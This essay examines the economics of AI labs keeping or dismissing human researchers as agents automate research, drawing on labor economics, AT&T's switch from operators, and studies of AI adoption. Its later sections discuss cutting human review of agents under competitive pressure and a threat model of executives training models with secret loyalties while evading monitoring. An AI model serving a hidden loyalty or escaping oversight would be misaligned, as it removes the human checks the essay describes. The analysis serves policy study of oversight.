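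*Adjustment Costs in Factor Demand* (Hamermesh and Pfann, 1996) explains that costs of this kind lead firms to change their inputs more slowly than events would otherwise warrant. But spreading out the changes doesn't always reduce the costs. In Oi's model it saves nothing, because each worker costs the same to hire and train. And if most of the damage comes from bad headlines and frightened colleagues, which a lab suffers once per round of dismissals, a single large cut minimizes the damage. In that case, a lab could reasonably go months without dismissing anyone and then dismiss hundreds of people in a day.

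### What research teams know

Firms seem to have a clear reason to hoard research staff. Hall (2002), in *Financing R&D*, notes that half or more of research spending usually goes on the pay of highly educated scientists and engineers. Their work builds up the firm's knowledge, which should earn profits for years. When they leave, the firm loses whatever they haven't written down. Halving a research team may therefore be harder to reverse than halving advertising for a year, because the remaining staff may be unable to explain why the last project failed.

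So a firm has good reason to keep research spending steady even when its sales fluctuate. It can't easily borrow to do this, since a lender can't seize a scientist's knowledge. Hall and Lerner (2009), in *Financing R&D and Innovation*, report that large established firms prefer to pay for research out of their own funds and manage their cash flow so that they can. This practice, which economists call research smoothing, spares a firm from breaking up a team after a bad year.

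Unlike the firms Hall had in mind, AI labs spend far less on pay than on compute, so keeping staff numbers steady is cheap for them.

Knowledge may be getting easier to keep without the people, though. A researcher who runs an experiment by hand may keep her reasons for each choice only in her memory, but agents leave transcripts that a lab can search long after the person who set the project has gone. Agents also need written instructions, so staff have to write down much of what they once passed on in conversation. The longer a lab works this way, the less it loses by dismissing a researcher, although it still loses any judgment that nobody has managed to write down.

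### The value of waiting

During World War II, some American employers hired more workers than they needed at the time, as "manpower insurance" to cover future orders and high turnover. This can make sense for a firm that may not be able to rehire people it lets go, though Biddle quotes a 1944 account that treats the practice as a waste of labor.

Here is an illustrative example with invented figures. A lab's agents seem able to replace 100 of its researchers, and it will know for certain in a year. Keeping the 100 until then costs $150 million, or $1.5 million each including overheads. If the lab dismisses them now and automation falls short, it loses $1 billion through delayed models and the cost of finding replacements, since some of the old staff will have gone to rivals. Call *p* the chance that automation falls short. The lab should keep the researchers if

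$$p \times \$1{,}000\ \text{million} > \$150\ \text{million}$$

which means if *p* is above 15%. At 20%, dismissing them has an expected cost of $200 million, and the lab keeps them even though it thinks they will most likely turn out to be unnecessary. At 10% the expected cost is $100 million, and it lets them go.

The lab will revise *p* as it sees more of what its agents can do. Suppose it starts at 30% and tests the agents by giving them large projects to finish with no human help. Agents good enough to replace the researchers would succeed 90% of the time, and agents that fall short would succeed 50% of the time. If the lab considers a fresh one-year commitment after each result, Bayes' rule gives:

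| Results so far | Chance that automation falls short | Expected cost of dismissing all 100 | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | $300 million | Keep them |
| One success | 19% | $192 million | Keep them |
| Two successes | 12% | $117 million | Dismiss them |
| Two successes, then a failure | 40% | $398 million | Keep them |

Two good results from the agents are enough to favor dismissal, but one bad result outweighs both, because agents good enough to replace the researchers would seldom fail. A lab that had dismissed everyone after the second success would badly want them back after the failure.

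That possibility makes it worth waiting even when *p* is below 15%. Say the lab is at 12% and could run a decisive trial within three months, during which the researchers would cost it $37.5 million. There is an 88% chance that the trial succeeds and the lab dismisses them, having spent only that. There is a 12% chance that it fails and the lab keeps them for the full year at $150 million. The average cost is

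$$0.88 \times 37.5 + 0.12 \times 150 = 51$$

million dollars, against $120 million for dismissing them immediately. With such a trial available, the lab should wait whenever *p* is above about 4%. No real trial settles the matter completely, so the right threshold would lie somewhere between 4% and 15%.

A lab has a reason to wait before dismissing a researcher because it can't count on rehiring her later, whereas if it keeps her, it can still dismiss her next quarter. This reason disappears once nothing the lab could learn would change its decision.

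The $1 billion loss matters as much as the probability of failure, and it should shrink as automation advances. In Tadepalli's model, a lab loses much less research capacity by dismissing researchers once AI can do nearly all the tasks. If the loss in the example fell to $300 million, the lab would keep everyone only if it put the chance of failure above 50%. Any useful work the researchers do in the meantime lowers the threshold. If that work is worth $100 million, the net cost of keeping them is only $50 million, and the threshold for the original $1 billion loss falls to 5%.

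A lab could also keep only some of the 100 researchers. The economist J. M. Clark observed in 1923 that firms often tried to keep a "nucleus" of their workforce through a depression, because a few people had experience that would be very costly to lose. Suppose 20 of the researchers could rebuild most of the team's work, so that keeping them for $30 million would avoid $600 million of the possible loss. Keeping the other 80 would cost $120 million and avoid the remaining $400 million. Keeping the 20 is then worthwhile if the chance of failure is above 5%, while keeping the 80 is worthwhile only if it is above 30%. At a 20% chance of failure, keeping all 100 is better than dismissing them all, but keeping only the 20 is better still. The case for waiting is therefore much stronger for a small core of staff than for a whole department.

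### When the need for people doesn't come back

None of these arguments supports keeping people forever. A factory that keeps idle workers through a slump expects orders to return, and it recovers the cost when they do. If automated research works, the demand for human researchers' old work may never return. In that case, the lab would not need to replace the people it dismisses, so keeping them would save no replacement costs. Even in Oi's model, a firm dismisses a worker once the value of what she produces falls permanently below her wage, regardless of what it has already spent on her.

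Severance pay doesn't protect a researcher for long either. Suppose she now adds nothing, earns $1 million a year, and would cost $400,000 to dismiss. The lab avoids the dismissal cost only if she resigns first. If there is a 10% chance of that each year, waiting a year saves the lab $40,000 on average but costs it $1 million in salary.

A permanent change can also make firm-specific skills a reason to dismiss someone rather than keep them. *Training, technological changes, and displacement* matches American data on training in each industry and occupation with surveys of workers who lost their jobs in the 1990s. Many of the older workers had been earning extra for skills specific to their firms. When new technology made those skills obsolete, their employers were still paying extra for them, so they dismissed these workers. The workers then lost more income than other displaced workers because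 no other employer would pay for the same skills. Similarly, a researcher who knows the quirks of her lab's training code is very safe while people maintain that code, but much less safe once agents have rewritten it.

Hoarding staff can explain a delay while the lab is unsure that the change is permanent. The length of the delay depends on how fast convincing evidence arrives, and AI may improve faster than a firm can carry out a round of dismissals. With the figures used here, a lab would wait months for the evidence, perhaps a year or two, and longer only if each new result left it as uncertain as before.

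### How AT&T replaced its operators

Some permanent changes have nevertheless taken decades. The largest American employer of the 1920s was AT&T, the telephone company, and more than half of its workers were operators who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Almon Strowger invented a machine to do this in 1889, but AT&T installed its first dial telephones only in 1919 and didn't replace its last local operators, on an island off California, until 1978. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) examines why the change took so long.

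AT&T tested some automatic switches in the early 1900s and found that they neither saved much money nor gave better service than operators did. Better switches alone weren't enough to replace the operators, because the rest of the business relied on them. Operators timed calls, wrote billing tickets, and helped callers who didn't know how to reach someone. In large cities, callers asked for an exchange by name before giving a number, so AT&T had to print letters beside the digits on the dial to let them dial the start of the name. It also had to issue new telephones and directories, teach the public to dial, rewire its exchanges, and persuade its local managers that the machines would work.

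Feigenbaum and Gross built a model of this difficulty. Each of a firm's activities combines its own task with one task that all the activities share, as connecting calls was at AT&T. Automating a task saves money, but so does doing both tasks the same way, because they fit together. Suppose an activity costs 1.00 before any savings, automating either task saves 0.10, and matching methods save 0.15:

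| Method | Cost per activity, before paying for the machines |
|---|---|
| People do both tasks | 0.85 |
| Machines do the shared task, people do the other | 0.90 |
| Machines do both tasks | 0.65 |

Replacing the operators alone would raise costs, even if the switches were free, but replacing everything would cut costs by almost a quarter. A firm like this changes nothing for a long time, then rebuilds the whole system at once when the machines become cheap or good enough to justify it.

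An AI lab might belong in the first row. Its meetings, code reviews and approvals exist so that people can follow the work, and agents help the lab little if they have to wait for all of them. Anthropic's idle Claude sessions seem to be an example of human and machine methods that don't yet fit together. Still, labs should get past this stage much faster than AT&T did, because they don't have to print a new directory for millions of customers, and agents can read the same documents and use the same software as the staff. A lab can therefore fit much of the new technology to its existing ways of working.

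The machines were working well by 1919, so the remaining six decades need another explanation, and Feigenbaum and Gross find it in the size of towns. A network of *n* customers has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible connections. With 100 customers that is 4,950, which a few operators can manage. With 45,000 it is more than a billion. The machines saved far more in big cities, so AT&T installed them there first:

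| City's rank by population in 1910 | Share with at least some dial service by 1940 |
|---|---|
| 1–50 | 98% |
| 51–100 | 79% |
| 101–500 | 31% |
| All others in the sample | 7% |

This part of the delay has no close counterpart at an AI lab. AT&T had to equip each exchange separately, sometimes in a new building, while a lab that has one good automated researcher can run copies of it wherever it has chips. AT&T was also a monopoly with regulated prices, but Feigenbaum and Gross doubt that regulation explains its slowness, because the rules rewarded spending on equipment and because Britain and Australia, where the state ran the telephones, took about as long. However, none of these three cases shows how fast a firm with a serious competitor would have moved.

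AT&T was also short of operators, and there is little sign that it was hoarding them. One official warned in 1930 that if the company kept growing at the same rate, it would soon need most of the young women in American cities. AT&T employed operators for decades after the invention of a machine that could replace them because, in most places, they still connected calls more cheaply or better. The history is therefore better evidence that people can stay useful for a long time than that a firm will keep them once they stop being useful.

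Where AT&T did install the machines, the number of operators in a city fell by nearly half and total telephone employment by about 30%. Its engineers had predicted that it would need 70% to 80% fewer operators, but it still needed people for long-distance calls, directory questions and emergencies. Older operators lost fewer jobs than younger ones, probably because the remaining work was harder. AT&T also hired more clerks, mechanics and electrical engineers, but not nearly enough to make up for the losses. The women who were operators when the machines arrived fared worst. Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Answering the Call of Automation*, traced them through later censuses and found that ten years on they were more likely than similar women to be in lower-paid work or to have no job.

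Telephone operator jobs declined slowly across the country, but individual exchanges cut them suddenly. In most of the smaller cities, every telephone switched to the new system on the same day. For months beforehand, the exchange had hired temporary operators for jobs it was about to abolish. An AI lab has one research organization and one set of tools, so it is more like a single exchange than the whole network.

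## Reasons to keep researchers beyond their research output

A researcher who no longer adds anything to her lab's work can still harm the lab by joining a rival. She knows which expensive experiments failed and what the lab plans to change in its next model. A lab might therefore go on paying her just to keep her away from its competitors.

### The market for AI researchers

In California, a lab can't use a contract to stop a researcher from joining a competitor. A state law dating from 1872 voids almost any agreement that prevents a person from working in a lawful profession, including non-compete clauses. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, so a researcher can resign from one and start at the other within days. She may not take documents or reveal trade secrets, but it is hard to prove where an idea in her head came from. Some companies still try to prove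 it in court. Apple is suing OpenAI, which employs more than 400 former Apple staff, and alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information out of job candidates.

Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* mentions that lawsuit and describes how often researchers changed labs in 2026. Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic in the same month. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, which she had co-founded, and reportedly returned to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement. Meta spent heavily on recruits, and several soon left.

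High pay alone doesn't seem to keep top researchers from leaving. Top researchers told Axios that they also care about access to compute, influence over what gets built, and freedom to pursue their own technical approach. This makes it harder to keep a researcher just to stop rivals from hiring her, because a lab that has given her chips to AI agents has removed one of her reasons to stay. Some researchers also expect automation to reduce their bargaining power, which gives them a reason to take the best offer now.

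### Inventors who join large companies

Some evidence from other industries suggests that firms pay for people partly to keep them from competitors. *Where Have All the "Creative Talents" Gone?* (Akcigit and Goldschlag, 2023) starts from a model of a large company and a startup. Suppose the large company's product earns $100 million. The startup employs an inventor with an idea for a better version, which would cost $50 million to develop and earn $130 million. The startup would develop it, because it would make $80 million and take over the market. The large company wouldn't, because it would spend $50 million to earn an extra $30 million.

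But the large company loses its $100 million if the startup succeeds. It can therefore outbid the startup for the inventor and not use her idea. If firms and inventors have equal bargaining power, she gets $90 million, compared with $40 million if only the startup wants to hire her.

To test this, Akcigit and Goldschlag linked patents to American payroll records for about 760,000 inventors between 2000 and 2016. They compared inventors who joined large, old firms (at least 21 years old, with at least 1,000 employees) with inventors who joined firms less than six years old. Each pair had changed jobs in the same quarter and sector, had similar records over the previous four years, and were close in age. The table gives the difference after the move:

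| Outcome | Inventors at large, old firms compared with those at young firms |
|---|---|
| Earnings | 12.6% higher |
| Patent applications | 6% fewer |
| Citations of their patents | 11.9% fewer |
| Citations per application | 11.3% fewer |
| Share of their citations that go to the employer's own patents | 37.7% higher |

Patenting fell after the move in both groups, but it fell further at the large firms. Promotion into management doesn't seem to explain the gap, since inventors at young firms were more likely to be managers. The results were similar for inventors who stayed with the firm that hired them.

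Akcigit and Goldschlag say their estimates aren't causal. Large firms may pay more for other reasons, and they may approve fewer projects without any wish to block a competitor. Patent and payroll records can't show whether anyone shelved an idea.

AI labs also differ from the large firms in the model. By the study's definitions, Google is a large, old firm, but Anthropic, founded in 2021, is a young one. A lab racing to replace its own AI model has little reason to shelve an improvement. The study is also about hiring, whereas a lab considering dismissals already employs its researchers. The model's account of bidding still applies, though. The amount a firm will pay for someone can depend on what it would lose if a competitor hired her, even if she produces nothing for the firm itself.

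### How long a secret is worth a salary

Suppose a researcher earns $1 million a year and contributes nothing. If the lab dismisses her today, she may take what she knows to a rival, at an expected cost to the lab of $3 million. Keeping her only postpones this, but her knowledge goes out of date in the meantime. If it loses half its value every *h* months and the lab keeps her for *T* months, the total cost in millions of dollars is

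$$\frac{T}{12} + 3 \times 2^{-T/h}$$

The first term is her pay, and the second is the damage she can still do when she leaves. The cheapest choice of *T* depends on how fast the knowledge ages:

| Time for her knowledge to lose half its value | Cheapest time to keep her | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4.6 months | $0.5 million |
| 6 months | 12.3 months | $1.7 million |
| 12 months | 12.7 months | $2.5 million |
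| 24 months | 1.3 months | $3.0 million |

If secrets go out of date quickly, the lab only needs to keep paying her for a few months. If they stay valuable for years, waiting for them to go out of date would cost the lab more than it would save. With these figures, it never pays to keep her for much longer than a year, whatever the value of *h*.

Automated researchers should make secrets lose their value sooner. If a rival's agents would find the same result in three months anyway, the lab can protect at most a three-month lead by keeping it secret.

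The calculation also assumes that she stops learning new secrets. If she stays on the research team, her knowledge stays current. A lab that wants to protect its secrets should therefore move her to other work or send her home on full pay, which British employers call garden leave. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had bound some British staff to paid non-competes of up to a year. In California a lab can offer paid leave, but it can't stop her from resigning and joining a rival the next day, so its offer has to be better than the rival's.

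Paying people to stay is a poor way to protect a secret that many of them know. Say each person who knows a secret has a 5% chance of moving to a rival in a given year. If three people know it, the chance that none moves that year is 86%. If 50 people know it, the chance is 8%, and once one has gone, there is little point in paying the other 49 to stay. Fear of rivals might therefore lead a lab to keep a few people who know the whole plan for the next model, but probably not a whole department.

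### The power to make dismissal expensive

Researchers may also keep their jobs because they can make dismissing them costly. In the 1980s the economists Assar Lindbeck and Dennis Snower asked why firms don't replace their staff with unemployed people who would do the same work for less. Their answer, insider-outsider theory, starts from the same hiring and training costs that Oi described. In the earlier example these costs came to $200,000 a year, so the researcher can earn up to $200,000 a year more than an equally good outsider would accept before the firm gains by replacing her.

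Lindbeck and Snower added that the insiders can raise these costs themselves by refusing to train newcomers or cooperate with them, and by making the newcomers' working lives unpleasant.

At an AI lab, the outsiders that could replace staff are AI agents. Staff can't bully agents into quitting, but the agents depend on them at first to write instructions, correct mistakes and supply examples of good judgment. Researchers who expect to lose their jobs may do this work badly, so a lab has a reason to promise them job security while it automates their work, but much less reason to keep that promise afterwards.

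Staff have most power when they act together, as OpenAI's did in November 2023. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on a Friday. By the following week, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within days. The employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging a sale of their shares at a high price. But they could credibly threaten to leave because Microsoft had plenty of chips and had offered to hire them, and OpenAI could do very little without them.

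### Campaigns in 2026

In 2026, researchers used their influence mainly on politics and safety. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticized. The argument had gone on for months, and *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) describes it using internal messages. Staff also say they helped persuade OpenAI to work with state lawmakers it had previously resisted.

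It isn't clear how much of this was due to the staff. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company's policy positions follow from what it sees in its own technology, and executives were also responding to a political backlash against AI.

Google DeepMind employees in London voted in the spring to unionize (Lovely, *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*). A further vote, due at the start of December, would let the union negotiate for 1,200 people. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that the organizers want the right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. Some staff have considered "research strikes", in which they would withhold work likely to significantly improve products such as Gemini, but keep making small updates so that managers didn't notice.

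Other campaigns failed. Google fired 50 employees in 2024 after protests against a contract with the Israeli government. More than 600 Google employees later asked the company not to make its AI available for classified work, but it signed a deal with the Pentagon. On October 1, OpenAI fired three people for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which Curi took as a sign that the company would tolerate only limited dissent.

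None of these campaigns was about saving research jobs, so they are only indirect evidence that researchers could prevent cuts. Researchers' influence also depends on their scarcity. Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026) describes how ordinary tech workers have lost much of the power they had over their employers a few years ago, especially because of AI.

### When the work can go on without them

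Lovely expects researchers to lose their leverage once companies can replace them with chips. Tadepalli's model suggests that individual researchers would lose it at a different speed than researchers acting as a group. The table uses the same lab as before, with 10 units of AI labor per researcher. It compares losing a fifth of the researchers with a walkout by nine-tenths of them, roughly the share of staff who signed the OpenAI letter.

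| Share of tasks AI can do | Research capacity lost if a fifth leave | Research capacity lost if nine-tenths leave |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 90% |
| 0.7 | 11% | 79% |
| 0.9 | 2.5% | 38% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 8% |

When AI can do 90% of the tasks, the lab would lose little research capacity if a fifth of its researchers left, but it would lose more than a third in a mass walkout. Researchers who act together can therefore keep their bargaining power for some time after each of them has become easy to replace. When AI can do every task, a mass walkout would reduce the lab's research capacity by only 8%.

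The researchers would also lose the option of moving to a rival. In 2023 OpenAI's staff could threaten to go to Microsoft, but if all the leading companies automate research at about the same time, none of them will need a rival's former staff. A researcher could still embarrass her lab by resigning in public, as the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon did in 2026 over its safety practices, but she can do that only once, and afterwards she has no say inside the company.

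Researchers who see this coming could use their present leverage to get protection that outlasts it, such as generous severance pay or shares they keep if dismissed. They would need an enforceable contract. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed that no military would use DeepMind's technology and that an independent ethics board would govern any AGI it built. Lovely recounts that the board met once, in 2015. DeepMind's founders tried to break away two years later, and Google kept them by raising pay for them and their staff. By 2024 Google was selling cloud computing to the Israeli military. If founders that valuable couldn't hold Google to its promises, researchers whom a lab no longer needs are unlikely to do better.

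### People to supervise the agents

Even if agents do all the research, a lab may want people to set the agents' goals, check their results and take responsibility for decisions. Former researchers would be well suited to this job because they can tell when a result looks wrong.

The number of jobs depends on how much checking the lab wants. People at Anthropic read about 50 flagged transcripts each week. If each takes half an hour, that is 25 hours, less than one person's working week. Reading all of the roughly 100,000 transcripts flagged each week would take 50,000 hours, enough work for 1,250 people. At $1 million each, they would cost $1.25 billion a year, or about 3% of a $40 billion compute bill. A lab could afford that, so it could employ many of its researchers as supervisors.

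Setting goals needs far fewer people, and taking responsibility for decisions may need only one. An executive can sign off on the work of a million agents as easily as on the work of ten, though she may not understand what she is signing. A lab might even keep someone in such a post mainly to have a person to blame if something goes wrong.

### What the law requires

A law could require labs to keep more people, but none now in force does. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from using their own models internally. It also protects employees who work on those risks if they report a danger. The law assumes that a lab has such employees, but it doesn't set a minimum number or require a person to approve what agents do.

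The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants. But it exempts AI systems built solely for scientific research, and most research and testing before a product reaches the market. The EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI comes closer to a staffing rule. Its signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, commit to giving the people responsible for managing the most serious risks enough staff, money and compute. But labs have a lot of room to decide what counts as enough, and the people they hire need not be researchers.

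Toner and colleagues noted in January that the transparency rules enacted by then didn't focus on how far AI research is automated. OpenAI has since backed a transparency bill in Illinois and a bill on independent audits in California. Audits would create work for people outside the labs, and for a few employees who answer the auditors' questions. None of these measures would stop a lab from running its research with a handful of people.

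### The temptation to review less

If human review isn't legally required, a lab has to weigh its benefits against the delay. Amdahl's law applies to review as well. If a colleague needs 10 hours to review a project, skipping the review saves 9% of the total time on a project that took people 100 hours, but 83% on one that took agents 2 hours.

A lab would still want some human checking out of self-interest. If a faulty training run wastes a day of compute, the lab bears the cost, so it will pay people to catch such mistakes until agents catch them better. It has a weaker reason to check for dangers that would mostly hurt others, such as a model that helps criminals break into hospital computers.

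Competition weakens that reason further. In a simple example, two labs each earn $10 billion a year with thorough review. If only one cuts back on review, it earns $14 billion and the other earns $5 billion. If both cut back, more goes wrong and each earns $8 billion. Each lab earns more by cutting back whatever its rival does, so both cut back and each earns $2 billion less than before.

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies wrote that every company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to work out how to pace automated AI development. If even a chief executive doesn't feel free to slow down alone, a supervisor employed to hold up the agents' work doesn't have a very secure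 job. Toner and colleagues expect companies to automate as fast as they can even if they dislike the resulting loss of oversight.

Once an AI reviewer catches more mistakes than a person does, a lab can cut its human reviewers and truthfully say that its products have become more reliable. But it would also lose reviewers who can refuse orders from the people who run the lab.

### Staff as a check on leaders

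*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that anyone who tries to seize power has always needed other people's help. A general needs soldiers, and a president who ignores the law needs officials who will carry out illegal orders. These people can refuse, warn others or work slowly, which limits what a leader can do. If AI systems can do their jobs and obey whoever controls them, a leader would no longer need to persuade them to help.

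The same applies inside an AI lab. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about secret loyalties, in which someone trains a model to serve one person's interests while it appears to behave normally. Today, an executive who wanted this would need help from researchers who understand the training process, and would have to hide it from the rest. With automated researchers, the executive might need only access to the agents and a way to avoid monitoring.

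Replacing staff with obedient agents makes it easier for a leader to keep a plan secret, because fewer people are in a position to expose it. If a plan needs the help of 50 employees, and each has a 2% chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one does is 64%. If it needs only three, the chance is 6%. The true figures could be higher or lower, because a leader would choose the most loyal people, and employees who see colleagues object may be more willing to object themselves.

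Employees don't always restrain the person at the top. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff used their power to bring back a chief executive whom the board had removed, overriding the body that was supposed to control him. Staff who own shares may also side with a leader who makes them rich. They are a useful check mainly because a leader can't count on all of them, rather than because they have good judgment.

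Other safeguards could provide some of the same protection. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend training AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, auditing models for secret loyalties, and giving several groups access to the most capable systems so that no one group has a monopoly. If these safeguards worked reliably, society would have less reason to care how many people a lab employs. But someone has to build them and keep them in place, and a leader who controls all the automated researchers could try to remove them.

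A lab that decides purely on cost will ignore this benefit of keeping staff, because most of it goes to people outside the company. A leader who wants fewer constraints may even see it as a reason to dismiss them. Governments therefore have a reason to care how labs replace their researchers, apart from any concern about lost jobs.

Rules about headcount wouldn't be enough to protect that interest. A researcher on garden leave is still on the payroll, but she can't see what the agents are doing and has no work she could refuse to do. Toner and colleagues point out that when automation moves quickly, a lab could sideline its staff before its hiring and firing changed. A government that wanted researchers to act as a check would have to ask who can see the agents' work and who can stop it.

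## Growth, competition and the speed of the change

A lab that needs fewer people for each project may still need more people in total if it takes on enough extra projects. Economists distinguish the *substitution effect*, which reduces headcount because AI does part of the work that people did, from the *scale effect*, which raises headcount because research becomes cheaper and the lab does more of it. Suppose a lab has 500 researchers, and agents cut the labor needed for each unit of research to a fifth. If the lab then does fifteen times as much research, it needs 1,500 researchers.

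### How much more research a lab would do

The result depends on the *price elasticity of demand*, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, turns this into a rule for employment in an industry. If each worker produces *A* units and earns a wage *w*, competition pushes the price down to *w*/*A*. The industry employs enough people to meet demand at that price, so employment is

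$$L = \frac{D(w/A)}{A}$$

where *D* is the amount customers buy. If the elasticity *e* is constant and wages don't change, *L* is proportional to

$$A^{e-1}$$

With *A* = 5, the rule gives:

| Elasticity of demand (*e*) | Output, compared with before | Headcount, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 times | 0.45 times |
| 1 | 5 times | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | 11 times | 2.2 times |
| 1.68 | 15 times | 3 times |

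Bessen's main example is cotton. Output per worker in American cotton textiles rose almost thirtyfold in the nineteenth century, but people bought a hundred times as much cloth, so the mills needed over three times as much labor. Cloth had been too expensive for many uses, and people found more uses for it as the price fell. By the late twentieth century people had most of the cloth they wanted, and further price cuts did little to increase sales. American mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, though imports caused some of that decline.

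An AI lab looks more like a cotton mill in 1820 than in 1958, because it has far more ideas than it can test. But wages are the only cost in Bessen's formula, and a lab spends more on compute than on staff. If salaries make up 30% of the cost of a unit of research and compute the other 70%, cutting the labor per unit to a fifth lowers the total cost by only 24%. With an elasticity of 1.5, the lab would do about 1.5 times as much research, and headcount would fall to 30% of its old level. To keep everyone, it would need an elasticity of almost 6.

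Cheaper labor alone is therefore unlikely to make a lab hire, but more compute could. A lab that gets four times as much compute in a year and does four times as much research needs twice as many people if the labor per unit of research halves, but only 80% as many if it falls to a fifth. So a lab can automate a lot of work and keep adding staff, as long as its compute grows faster than the labor it needs per unit of research falls.

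The scale effect also requires that each unit of output still needs some human work. If a project takes 100 hours of human work and AI reduces this to 20, the lab needs five times as many projects to keep its staff busy. If AI reduces it to one hour, the lab needs a hundred times as many. If AI reduces it to zero, no number of projects will keep them busy. Bessen excludes this case from the formula because machines have rarely replaced labor completely, but in a fully automated lab they would. Such a lab would employ people only if they cost less than the compute that could do their work.

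Even before then, growth may not protect people if AI can fill the new jobs. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labor market in which AI workers compete with people for positions. At an elasticity of 1.5, where Bessen's rule predicts more jobs, unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points, with reduced hiring accounting for more of the lost jobs than layoffs. The rise in unemployment shrinks to 0.7 points at an elasticity of 4, and to almost nothing at 8. AI does about a third of the work whether or not firms can grow, but firms that can't grow put it into positions that people hold instead of new ones. The exact thresholds depend on the simulation's assumptions, so they are weak evidence about any real lab.

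### What happened at firms that adopted AI

Two large studies from 2026 seem to disagree about what firms do. The one with the better design, Raymond and Dillon's *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026), found less hiring but no extra departures. Raymond and Dillon followed 5,414 multinational firms that were already customers of GitHub, the code-hosting company, when it launched its Copilot coding assistant for businesses in January 2023. Firms that choose a new tool early often differ from those that wait, so simply comparing them is misleading. But these firms had contract reviews with GitHub on dates fixed before Copilot existed, and buying Copilot was easier at a review. Raymond and Dillon could therefore compare firms that happened to have an early review with firms that had a late one.

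A year after their review, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still waiting to be reviewed. For the firms that adopted because of the review, the estimates imply that technical hiring fell 29%, from about 55 people a quarter to 39. Separations didn't change. Technical headcount didn't change either, because 16 fewer hires a quarter is very small compared with an average workforce of 8,000. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40%. Hiring of experienced engineers held steady, but the new recruits had 1.3 more years of potential experience and more often held advanced degrees.

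This is close to what Oi's theory of hiring costs predicts when the value of a worker's output falls a little. It is easy to blame AI for too much of the fall in hiring, because hiring rates also fell by a third between 2022 and 2024 at firms that never adopted Copilot.

In *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) found job growth instead. They matched payments to AI companies with employment records for 21,559 American firms, and compared firms that had started paying for AI with firms that would start later and spend at a similar rate. Among the third of adopters that spent most per employee, headcount was 10.2% higher on average over the two years after adoption, and entry-level headcount was 12% higher. The other two-thirds showed no change.

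The heavy spenders averaged 27 employees, and many adopters had venture capital. They also differed from the comparison firms in three of the 11 months tested before they adopted AI, so some of the growth may have begun earlier. A startup that has just raised money tends to buy software and hire people at the same time. Growth also varied with size in a third study, by the payroll company Gusto. Axios' *Small businesses that adopt AI hire more workers* (2026) reports that adopters with fewer than ten employees grew by 10% in a year, while larger adopters stayed the same size.

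Part of any growth may come from taking competitors' customers. According to Fortune's *AI is changing work faster than the data can keep up* (2026), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson said of Kharazian and colleagues' results that AI adopters can take customers from other firms, so employment can rise at the adopters while it falls overall. Brynjolfsson's own analysis of payroll data found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed jobs such as software engineering fell 16% relative to their less exposed peers. The source of new customers doesn't matter to a single lab deciding about its own staff, but the leading labs can't all grow by taking customers from one another.

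Among large companies in general, *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found no large-scale fall in headcount up to 2025, though it compares averages and can't separate AI from other causes. In a survey reported by Atlanta Fed (2026), American executives expected AI to raise productivity by 2.25% over three years and lower headcount by 1.2%. These forecasts imply only about 1% more output. In Bessen's formula, that is an elasticity of just under 0.5, so the executives apparently expected the substitution effect to dominate.

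A leading lab has thousands of employees, like the firms in Raymond and Dillon's study, but it grows at the pace of a startup. It also uses AI far more than the firms in either study did. Copilot in those years mostly completed lines of code and answered questions. Kharazian and colleagues' heavy spenders paid about $34 a month per employee, while the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of inference a *day* in August. The studies show that firms adjust first by hiring fewer juniors, but they are weaker evidence of how much a lab would adjust.

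### A month's lead and a year's payroll

A lab that saves money on labor can keep it or spend it on faster progress. Competition favors spending it, because a lead in AI is valuable and doesn't last. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that, by Epoch AI's count, the top position on its capabilities index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. Revenue can move quickly too. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) recounts that OpenAI looked unbeatable until the fall of 2025, then Google took the lead, and by spring Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in sales to businesses.

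Suppose a lab has revenue of $50 billion a year, half the combined figure that Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* gives for OpenAI and Anthropic. Suppose also that a new model raises the lab's revenue by half, and that half of the increase is left after the cost of running the model. By this rough estimate, releasing the model a month earlier, with its successor still due on the original date, would earn the lab about $1 billion. Two months' head start would therefore cover the $2 billion needed to pay 2,000 researchers $1 million each for a year.

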